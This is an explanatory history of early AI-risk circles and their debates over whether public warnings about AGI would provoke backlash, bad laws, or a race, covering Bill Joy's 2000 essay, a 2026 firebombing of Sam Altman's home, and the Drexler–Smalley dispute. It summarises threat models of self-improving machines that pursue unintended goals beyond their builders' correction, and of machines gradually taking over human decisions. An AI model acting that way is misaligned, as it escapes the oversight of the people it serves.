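# Early fears that public alarm about AI would cause a backlash or speed up a race to AGI

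## Who feared public alarm, and what they feared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. In the 2000s and early 2010s, few people thought much about whether it might be dangerous. Those who did were a small circle of programmers, philosophers and donors, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Many of them believed that AGI could end human life. Many also believed that loud public warnings could frighten voters, politicians and companies into reactions that made the world less safe.

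Public alarm here means widespread fear of AI among people outside the field, and the demands for action that follow. Open campaigning means warning the general public and asking governments to limit AI. The quiet approach means doing research and persuading selected people in private, without open campaigning. Much of what the circle did fell between the two. Its members blogged, gave interviews and held public conferences, which spread the idea that AI could be dangerous without asking any government to act on it.

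### The people and their organisations

The circle grew out of mailing lists and was thinking about frightened audiences before it had an organisation. From 1991 the Extropians list brought together transhumanists, who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Those who argued there about superhuman AI included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who joined as a teenager. A second list, SL4, carried its first message in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank future technologies by how hard people find it to consider them calmly. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale as a tool for spreading ideas in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, and added that careful wording could make even level four easier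 on newcomers.

In July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. On tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It hired its first executive director in 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area in 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to its *Transparency and Financials*.

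The institute stayed small throughout. The best account of its size and finances at one point in time is Karnofsky (2011), notes by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell on a conversation with the institute's staff. They told him it had four full-time employees with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and a few researchers and visiting fellows who received room and board, some of whom also received $1,500 a month. It spent about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

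Bostrom founded the other main organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. According to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*, its funding was a small portion of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that FHI had an initial term of three years and, in its early period, three salaried researchers besides the director. It received £1.3 million from Martin's school at Oxford between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. AI was at first one interest among several, and the institute spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became more central around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in 2009, and its chapter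 on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

The two institutes shared a readership. Hanson, Yudkowsky and others began writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning, grew out of it by 2009. Yudkowsky wanted a community of people who made fewer thinking errors, partly because he expected humanity to get only one attempt at AGI. Many of the arguments about publicity took place on LessWrong, often in comment threads.

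### Why they thought AGI dangerous

The argument began before the circle did, in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Bostrom added the worry that a machine would pursue the goal its builders actually gave it, which might differ from the one they intended. If the machine were far more capable than its builders, they might have no way to correct the mistake afterwards. Hanson took part in these discussions for years but did not accept the whole argument, and he expected a slower, more gradual change.

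Yudkowsky himself was late to recognise the danger. In January 2000, he wanted a self-improving AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005 (*The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky 2000). He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction and superhuman AI the best hope of preventing it. The MIRI timeline places his realisation that a superintelligence need not share human morality between 2000 and 2003. Campos and Schiff write that the institute turned from speeding up AGI to countering its risks in 2005 (*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*). The turn was probably more gradual than that, since the institute had already published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long work on how to give a machine humane goals, in 2001.

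Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 already contains most of the fear of public alarm. He expected a substantial part of the population to react badly to the prospect of superhuman AI, and he listed audiences whose reactions his side needed to worry about, including chief executives, Greenpeace, televangelists, TV reporters and unemployed truck drivers. On the easiest path, he wrote, politicians would not interfere and the "citadels of technophobia" would be "worrying about something else". An earlier version of the plan had the final AI running across many computers on the internet, but he dropped that idea largely because it would give regulators and protesters a tempting target.

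At that point the fear of a backlash needed no special defence, because anyone who wanted AGI within ten years would see a ban on funding as a loss. But someone who thinks AGI may kill everybody would, at first sight, welcome a ban that delays it. People who came to see AGI as a threat and still feared a backlash therefore needed a further argument, such as that the law would stop careful researchers and miss reckless ones, or that the alarm would bring AGI closer. Most of the later dispute is about whether such arguments hold.

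### The choice between warning and silence

Nobody had built anything close to AGI in those years, so campaigners could not have asked for a product to be safety-tested or recalled. They would have had to ask for limits on research, such as a moratorium, an end to public grants, a duty to disclose projects, or perhaps a treaty. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had made the best-known appeal of this kind in 2000, when he urged scientists to give up certain technologies altogether. Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the subject became a major public issue. He considered funding bans and disclosure rules more plausible, and noted that a sufficiently awkward law might force his project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

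The circle knew that a warning could also do good by bringing in researchers to work on the problem and donors to fund them, and by making AI developers more careful. For example, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Tallinn heard the argument without any campaign, but he could not have heard it if it had been kept private.

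In *Re: The next 100 months*, an October 1999 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1999) described a trade-off in how openly an AI project should seek support. He had earlier posted a hoped-for timeline in which the institute he planned to found would announce in 2007 that it was testing an AI, in a press release full of technical jargon that never used the word "Singularity". Another member, Bryan Moss, remarked that a press release from the Singularity Institute would almost certainly have the word in it somewhere. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that a project that keeps too quiet does not get the resources it needs, while one that gathers its supporters openly risks panicking "the technophobes". He leaned towards openness because opponents could panic whatever he did, and because he still thought honesty was the best policy in a liberal democracy.

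Less than three months later, in *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) posted ten rules for talking to the public. He advised speakers to shock an audience enough to make it feel something, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night", and to say only what was true. At this stage he proposed to manage alarm mostly through wording and choice of audience, and only a little through secrecy.

He also wrote in the plan that the quiet path works only if nobody outside a technically minded minority hears of the idea, believes it or passes it on. He thought this improbable, because someone else would spread the idea if his own side did not. The same objection applies to every version of the quiet approach. One group's silence prevents a bad reaction only to the extent that others stay silent too, and novelists, journalists and rival researchers had not promised to do so.

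### Five feared reactions and four links

Over the following decade and a half, members of the circle and people near it worried about five harmful reactions in particular:

- Guilt by association: listeners would lump those who warned about AGI together with cranks, cultists or violent enemies of technology, and would dismiss the warning on that account.
- Lost scientific standing: AI researchers would come to regard the subject as disreputable, so that no serious scientist could afford to work on it.
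- Politicization: one party or political tribe would adopt the warning as a badge, and its opponents would reject it for that reason.
- Unworkable law: legislators under pressure would pass rules that hampered careful developers and did little about careless, secret or foreign ones.
- A race among states or firms: governments or companies that learned how powerful AGI could be would hurry to build it before their rivals and would cut safety to save time.

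The first two fears can easily overlap, as *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post critical of Yudkowsky's public statements, describes. When a spokesman makes claims that most listeners find incredible, some of them think less of the whole subject. Other people, who might have judged the subject on its merits, keep away to avoid being associated with the claims. This second group does more damage, since it can include people who never heard the original statement. However, the post is about the effect of particular boasts by Yudkowsky, and a more careful speaker might have avoided that effect.

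Each of the five fears comes true only if someone sends the message, the relevant audience hears it, that audience reacts in the harmful way, and the harm outweighs the good the message does. Suppose that in 2008 the Singularity Institute had petitioned Congress for a moratorium on AGI research. The fear of unworkable law would have come true only if members of Congress had noticed a petition from an organisation with a handful of staff, then passed a law that stopped university groups and left secret projects alone. The damage would also have had to exceed the value of any researchers, money and caution the petition brought in.

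A little arithmetic shows how the links combine. If each of the first three has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, then all three hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Write *p* for the chance that a message leads to the harmful reaction, *H* for the size of the harm and *B* for the good the message does on average. Silence is the better choice only when

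*p* × *H* > *B*.

A small *p* therefore doesn't justify dismissing a fear. Any one warning could be unlikely to lead to a race to build AGI, yet the possibility of a race could still be the strongest reason for silence, because *H* might then include human extinction. Given Yudkowsky's point about other messengers, *p* should include only the risk that a warning adds to what people would have heard anyway, and *B* only the good it adds.

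The fears also involve different audiences. Scientific standing depends on a few thousand AI researchers, politicization depends on voters and party leaders, and a race depends on people who control very large budgets. A warning could alarm one of these audiences without reaching another, so some of the five fears could come true while others do not.

### The evidence about motives

People who decide against a public campaign seldom write down why. An abandoned newspaper article leaves no trace, and when one colleague talks another out of writing to a senator, only the two of them remember it. The record of what the circle thought about publicity therefore overrepresents people who argued in writing, especially Yudkowsky, who wrote a great deal. His messages from 1999 and 2000 are good evidence of his own views at the time but weak evidence of anyone else's.

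Much of the remaining evidence is recollection. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its life, describes his final report as something like an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Memories may be less reliable on this subject than on most, because people who once kept quiet now have reasons to present their silence as prudence or to confess it as a mistake. The recollections also do not all point towards secrecy. Sandberg remembers that FHI's ethos favoured reaching out to policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public.

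Organisations may also have stayed quiet for reasons unrelated to public alarm. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of producing patents and commercial inventions, because knowledge generally useful for building AGI could help someone build a dangerous one. A person can fear leaking know-how to other developers and still warn the public loudly about AI. A shortage of money is another possible explanation. In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers, who felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would respect, and the Singularity Institute had four salaried employees in 2011. Organisations of that size might well have run no national campaign even if nobody in them had feared the effects of one.

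## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the link to anti-technology radicals

Bill Joy had the public platform that the small institutes lacked. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and had helped create the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could drive humanity to extinction, and asked scientists to give up parts of them. The issue went on sale on 13 March. In a news report that day, John Markoff (2000) described Joy as an unlikely prophet who was breaking ranks with an optimistic industry. By 17 March Joy had appeared on NPR, CNN, Fox News, *Good Morning America* and three other channels or programmes, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*.

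Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had listed the audiences that might react badly to the prospect of superhuman AI. Joy addressed most of them in a single week and centered the opening of his case on a long quotation from a murderer. His essay is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether listeners reject a warning because of the people they associate with it.

### The argument of the essay

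Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he took the idea seriously from Kurzweil, whom he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

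One passage in the book troubled Joy more than the rest, and he reprinted it at length. It assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make all the decisions, or some people keep control of them. In the first case, nobody would have to choose to hand over power. People would accept one machine decision after another because the results were better, until society had become so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second case, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. It might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or look after them like domestic animals if it were kind.

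Joy revealed only after the passage that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. (In Kurzweil's book, too, the name doesn't appear until the reader turns the page.) Joy called the attacks murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he himself could easily have been the next target. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, "but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". He saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

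Joy agreed with Kaczynski only that people might drift into dependence on machines, and did not endorse his wish to be rid of industrial society. He also knew that Kaczynski's name would affect how people received the passage. Before writing the essay, he had handed friends the book, let them read the passage and watched them discover that Kaczynski had written it, though he did not describe their reactions.

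Joy had a more respectable source for much the same conclusion, and could have made his case from it alone. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared humanity to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years of the arrival of placental mammals from the north. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, superior robots would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

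Joy grouped robots with the other two technologies because he thought all three could self-replicate. A bomb goes off only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecule-sized machine that copies itself can become many and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot might then be possible. He thought it would be only a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves. He wrote little about the problem that later occupied Yudkowsky, that a machine might pursue a goal its builders never intended.

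### What Joy asked people to give up

Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Humanity could spread into space, but it might take its dangers along and would leave most people behind. It could also build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Eric Drexler, the founder of the Foresight Institute, had proposed. Joy feared that such a defence could itself attack the living world.

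That left relinquishment, by which Joy meant holding back technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the search for some of the knowledge behind them. The definition leaves open which knowledge people should stop pursuing and who would decide. Joy probably did not mean all of genetic engineering, because elsewhere in the essay he welcomed rice with built-in vitamin A, provided its developers took proper care. Several critics nevertheless thought he was asking for an end to whole fields.

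His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The American reasoning, as he told it, was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so a country is safer if it never creates them. This reasoning applies fairly well to any technology that is hard to invent and easy to copy. The precedent is weaker in another respect, because a weapons treaty can forbid one purpose and still allow laboratories to study disease, whereas Joy conceded that his three technologies did not divide clearly into military and commercial uses.

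Joy called verifying relinquishment difficult but not unsolvable. He wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. That was a poor model, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system of its own. Under Joy's plan, companies would have to open their work to inspectors, so they would need new protections for their intellectual property, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice.

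Joy also feared an arms race over these technologies. He thought it was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. But unlike those who wanted to keep quiet about the dangers, he hoped for a much larger discussion among people from many backgrounds. He wrote that the dangers had received too little publicity because nobody profits from publicising them.

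### The replies

Silicon Valley was unimpressed by Joy's essay. Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, collected reactions three weeks after it came out. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, called relinquishment impossible, and also foolish because other countries might develop the technology. Moravec thought it inevitable and desirable that people would turn into robots. John Koza, who worked on genetic programming, pointed out that scientists had discussed the same worries years before. None of the three mentioned Kaczynski. Joy told Chaudhry that he had seen no broad outpouring of concern in the industry and that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily.

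The most sympathetic critics were John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accepted that there could be trouble but thought Joy had looked at technology in isolation. Their examples were nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of damaged reactors slowed its growth drastically. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable only a year before Joy wrote, until boycotts and protests put their makers on the defensive. Brown and Duguid also doubted that robots were anywhere near dangerous, since computer science was about as far as ever from giving machines the common sense of a five-year-old.

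Thomas Malthus had predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid argued that both men helped to prevent what they predicted, because people heard the warnings and acted. If so, public alarm is one of the forces that keep technology safe. Someone who feared a backlash could answer that the same forces slowed the building of nuclear power stations but did not rid the world of nuclear weapons. Brown and Duguid complained that Joy, like Malthus and Wells, had sounded the alarm without thinking much about how society might respond. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) repeated that recognising the problems was vital, and added that without context the threats would seem too large and the solutions too small.

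Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, was much harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he objected that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it could. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. If only some of them did, responsible people would leave the most dangerous tools to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Relinquishment would also mean that billions went on dying of diseases that the same technologies might cure. More also disagreed with Joy about values, and said that mere survival would not justify giving up the search for knowledge.

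More mixed these arguments with attacks on Joy himself. He accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" and of frightening a public already too afraid of technology, and he complained that Joy had never contacted the Extropy Institute before publishing. Some of this was fair criticism of Joy's reading, but More also made a mistake. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off Joy's fears, when the conversation in the bar was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also placed Joy in a line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked free inquiry, and compared relinquishment to the fantasies of hippies. He did not mention Kaczynski, although that comparison would have been the most damaging.

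More thought that less cautious developers would ignore any restraint, so open societies had to speed up development and work on defences at the same time. This matters for the fear of a race, because at least one reader answered a call to stop by urging his own side to go faster. But he had wanted faster progress long before he read Joy, so his reply is weak evidence that the essay changed anybody's plans.

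In October, Kurzweil (2000) responded in *Promise and Peril*. He accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, and said he often defended it against sceptics, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that banning a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline that researchers not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard, designed by Merkle, would make replicating machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil took some comfort from the example of computer viruses, because defences had kept their damage to a tiny fraction of the benefit of networks.

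Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski, this time against Joy. In the passage, Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot discard its bad parts and keep the good ones, and that progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil again named the writer only afterwards, and said he agreed with him about how entangled the benefits and risks are. The quotation fits awkwardly with Kurzweil's own proposal of fine-grained relinquishment, which assumes that people can discard at least a few of the bad parts. Elsewhere he wrote that Kaczynski's "deplorable tactics" underscored the futility of giving up all technology. This is mild guilt by association, because the bombings are not evidence about whether a society could manage without modern technology.

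### Whether the quotation sank the proposal

Guilt by association lets people dismiss a proposal without examining the reasons for it. Sometimes this is sensible. If Kaczynski had claimed to have seen a secret robot factory, his character would have been a good reason to doubt him. But the passage Joy quoted doesn't depend on Kaczynski's word, so readers can judge whether it is plausible without knowing who wrote it. The association can influence even people who recognize the fallacy. A senator might find Joy's reasoning sound and still keep away from it for fear of a headline linking her to the Unabomber.

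Calling critics of technology "Luddites" is another way to dismiss them, though it doesn't link them to a murderer. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and people now use the name for anyone they want to describe as an enemy of progress. Joy tried to preempt the label by telling his readers that he was no Luddite and citing his career as proof. He also defended two environmentalist friends against it, after a newspaper headline warned that the Luddites might keep vitamin-enriched rice from the world. Brown and Duguid introduced him with the words "No luddite". The label was still in use in 2015, when a Washington think tank used it for a mock award to people who warned about AI.

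In March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complained that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had pounced on one extract, the Kaczynski passage, though it named none of them. The Register thought the essay well worth reading, but doubted that Joy's system of verification was practical or that robots on the scale he feared would exist within its readers' lifetimes, if ever.

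The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel emphasized this connection the most. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) answered the essay line by line and was alarmed that Joy accepted Kaczynski's premises, since Kaczynski had followed them to their conclusion and become a bomber. Toth-Fejel also explained what he thought was wrong with the premises, without which his objection would be guilt by association. He argued that they rested on measuring human beings by their usefulness, and that they left out the possibility that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it into machines could also use that understanding to improve their own.

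A hostile article for designers shows how Joy's association with the Unabomber could grow stronger with time. The original text of *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), on James Woudhuysen's website, acknowledged Joy's disgust at the bombings and argued mostly about cost, for instance that new chip factories already demanded hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A preface written years later, which recommends a television drama about the Unabomber, recalls Joy's essay as a doom-mongering attack that came with "a friendly reference to the Unabomber" and doesn't mention that Joy condemned the bombings.

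Still, Joy's proposal failed more because of its content than because he quoted Kaczynski. Merkle, Moravec, More, and Brown and Duguid rejected relinquishment without mentioning Kaczynski, and all their objections would have applied to an essay that quoted only Moravec. Their most common objection was that people, companies and countries would never all agree to stop, and Joy had no convincing answer to it. The quotation did not prevent him from getting a hearing either, since a week of broadcasts followed publication.

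Kurzweil had printed the passage before Joy did, and he went on to quote Kaczynski with approval, yet none of these critics treated him as a friend of the Unabomber. He was well known to be in favour of technology. The association was a danger to Joy because he concluded that people should give up certain technologies, which sounded somewhat like Kaczynski's own conclusion. Anyone who asked for limits on AI research would have run some of the same risk, even without quoting Kaczynski.

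However, this evidence comes from people who replied, and most of them were technologists with reason to resist relinquishment in any form. Readers who stopped reading at the Unabomber's name, or politicians who decided not to call Joy back, would have left no written reply. The quotation may have lost him an unknown number of allies among them.

### What became of Joy's campaign

Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* in October that Joy had been giving at least one talk or publishing at least one follow-up article a week since the essay appeared, and that he was about to lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Joy also published a short list of recommendations in the *Washington Post*, but the list received less attention than he had hoped.

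Joy had left Sun by December 2003. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said that he stood by everything he had written and only wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting someone else, such as the Unabomber. He had written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the world no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second proposed solutions, but he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him. He said that few of the criticisms of his essay had seemed well considered, and that the most interesting ones concerned what needed to be done. He admitted that the essay would have been less striking if it had offered solutions.

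His hopes had also shifted away from governments. He now said that scientific communities should police themselves, with international organisations taking the lead, and that they would probably accept this only after a catastrophe. *Silicon Valley Saga* (Grimes, 2005), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2005, reported that Joy was going into venture capital. No country gave up robotics, genetic engineering or nanotechnology, and none passed the sort of hasty ban that Yudkowsky had worried about. Joy was famous and had frightened a large audience, so the Singularity Institute, with its handful of staff, could hardly have expected to provoke a bigger political reaction.

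### The fear of being linked with violence

Joy's only connection with Kaczynski was one line of reasoning. A movement that warns of extinction can face a more direct form of the problem if one of its own followers decides that violence is justified. Someone who believes that a few company directors are about to kill everyone, and that no law will stop them, may consider attacking them even if every campaigner he has heard of opposes it. Such an attack would be terrible in itself, and it would also give other people grounds to treat peaceful campaigners as dangerous.

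By December 2012, LessWrong's leaders were worried about talk of violence. In the thread *new censorship against hypothetical violence*, Yudkowsky proposed that moderators could delete any post or comment that advocated or asked about violence against identifiable real people or groups, along with replies that repeated the details. Members could still discuss violence against aliens or against imaginary people in moral puzzles. One member asked how identifiable a target had to be and how hypothetical the violence, and whether the rule would cover a comic he had helped make about the idea that the threat of a popular uprising keeps a democracy working well. Others argued that people who are unsure whether violence is right most need someone to talk them out of it. Some members judged the rule chiefly by its effect on the forum's reputation. The rule did not single out violence related to AI,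 so it is only indirect evidence that the LessWrong circle feared a link between warnings about AI and attacks on AI researchers.

Ten years later Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, remarked that the idea of slowing AI down made people think of terrorism. Laws, treaties and persuasion can also slow a technology. If people who already worried about AI thought of terrorism instead, the fear of being linked with violence may have discouraged them from considering these peaceful options.

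The link became concrete on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had published six long posts online since January, one of which warned that AI would lead to human extinction. He had also belonged to the chat server of Pause AI, a group that protests against advanced AI development. In early December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

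Prosecutors said the accused man carried out the attack because he believed AI could cause human extinction, and investigators reportedly found that he had a document containing a plan to kill Altman and a list of other AI figures (Israel National News, *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*). Police also detained two people over a separate shooting at Altman's home, and it was unclear whether the incidents were connected. In June police were looking for a young woman who might have helped the accused man (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). No court had yet tested the prosecutors' account of his motive. If that account is right,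 warnings of extinction were part of his reasoning, but his state of mind may also have mattered, and he could have encountered the same warnings in films, newspapers or statements by AI companies.

Campaigners quickly distanced themselves from the man. Pause AI removed him from its server. Stop AI, another protest group, said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever" and repeated its demand that the industry stop developing frontier AI, as quoted in The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. The moderator's warning was more useful evidence than either response because it came four months before the attack, so it could not have been an attempt to limit the damage. It also showed that a campaign can do little about a stranger in its chat room beyond warning him, banning him or calling the police.

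There is less evidence that opponents used the attack against campaigners. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that the suspect had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the server, after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The Decoder put the suspect's probable allegiance to Pause AI in its headline. Both reported facts of public interest, but they also linked the group's name to the crime. In his first response, Altman instead connected the attack with a critical profile of himself and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He also attributed some criticism of the industry to sincere concern, according to The News International's *Man arrested for allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house*.

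AI companies may also come to treat campaigners as a security problem. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was building a system to follow anti-AI activism. After an attack like the one in April, a company has good reason to look out for threats to its staff. But a system that followed activism in general would mostly watch peaceful people.

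## The fear that AI risk would lose its standing among scientists

Joy's warning covered nanotechnology as well as robots, and nanotechnology researchers had government grants to protect. The most prominent chemist among them told the public that the danger was impossible. People who worried about AGI had reason to expect a similar response from AI researchers.

The feared sequence begins when a popular book, film or speech tells the public that a technology could end human life, and no one has yet published technical work on the danger that specialists respect. Specialists then hear from outsiders that their field may be deadly. Some feel accused of recklessness, and others worry that frightened politicians will cut their funding. (AI researchers remembered funding collapses in the 1970s and the late 1980s, though broken promises rather than fear had caused those.) The easiest defence is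 to say that the danger is imaginary. Once enough respected scientists have said so, a doctoral student who wants to study the danger has to explain to a hiring committee why she works on something her seniors call fantasy. Most such students pick another topic. So the technical work that might have changed the specialists' minds never gets done, and the subject still looks like one for outsiders.

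Losing standing among scientists would have hurt the AI-risk circle more than ordinary unpopularity. Solving the technical problem required people who understood AI, and any solution would be useless unless the people building AI adopted it. The Singularity Institute was far too small to manage without AI researchers.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in position and join them with atomic precision. They could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler hoped for manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves, and machines able to think, could endanger humanity and every other living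 thing. He called one of these threats "grey goo", a mass of replicators that spreads out of control and consumes the living world. He thought the technology was inevitable and wanted society to prepare for it, which was the purpose of the Foresight Institute.

Drexler had published a technical article on the idea in 1981, but his detailed engineering case, *Nanosystems*, appeared only in 1992. By then many people knew nanotechnology as a story about tiny robots. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, read Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said that it had led him into nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of federal funding for the field, and he also did more than anyone else to discredit the book's central idea.

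Smalley objected in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that a machine controlling each of them would need more "fingers" than could fit into the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because the atoms would bond to them and could not be released. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that assemblers needed no such fingers, since they would guide whole molecules, much as enzymes do in living cells. Baum (2003) introduced this letter and three more in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, published in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing confined to water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes or roaming robots, only computers, conveyors and positioning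 devices that brought molecules together. The exchange ended without agreement, with Smalley arguing that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that Drexler had never shown that more than a very few reactions would work.

The letters also contain evidence about Smalley's motive. Drexler quoted him as saying that the federal programme should go forward and that "we should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology". According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. The Foresight Institute, which sided with Drexler, said Smalley had tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding. In his last letter, Smalley described a talk he gave to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays beforehand, and nearly half assumed that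 self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the students were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he invited other chemists to help him reassure them.

Smalley's conduct closely fits the feared sequence, but he might have reached the same scientific conclusion even with no grant to protect. A chemist who sincerely thought assemblers were impossible would also want to calm frightened children. Drexler feared an angry public too. He warned that false reassurance would eventually fail and expose scientists to a destructive backlash.

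Two days after the exchange appeared, on 3 December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion for five federal agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008. An earlier version of the bill had included a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, had technical merit. If it did, the study was to produce a timeline and a research agenda. In the final act, Congress ordered only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures, as chemists could already make them do.

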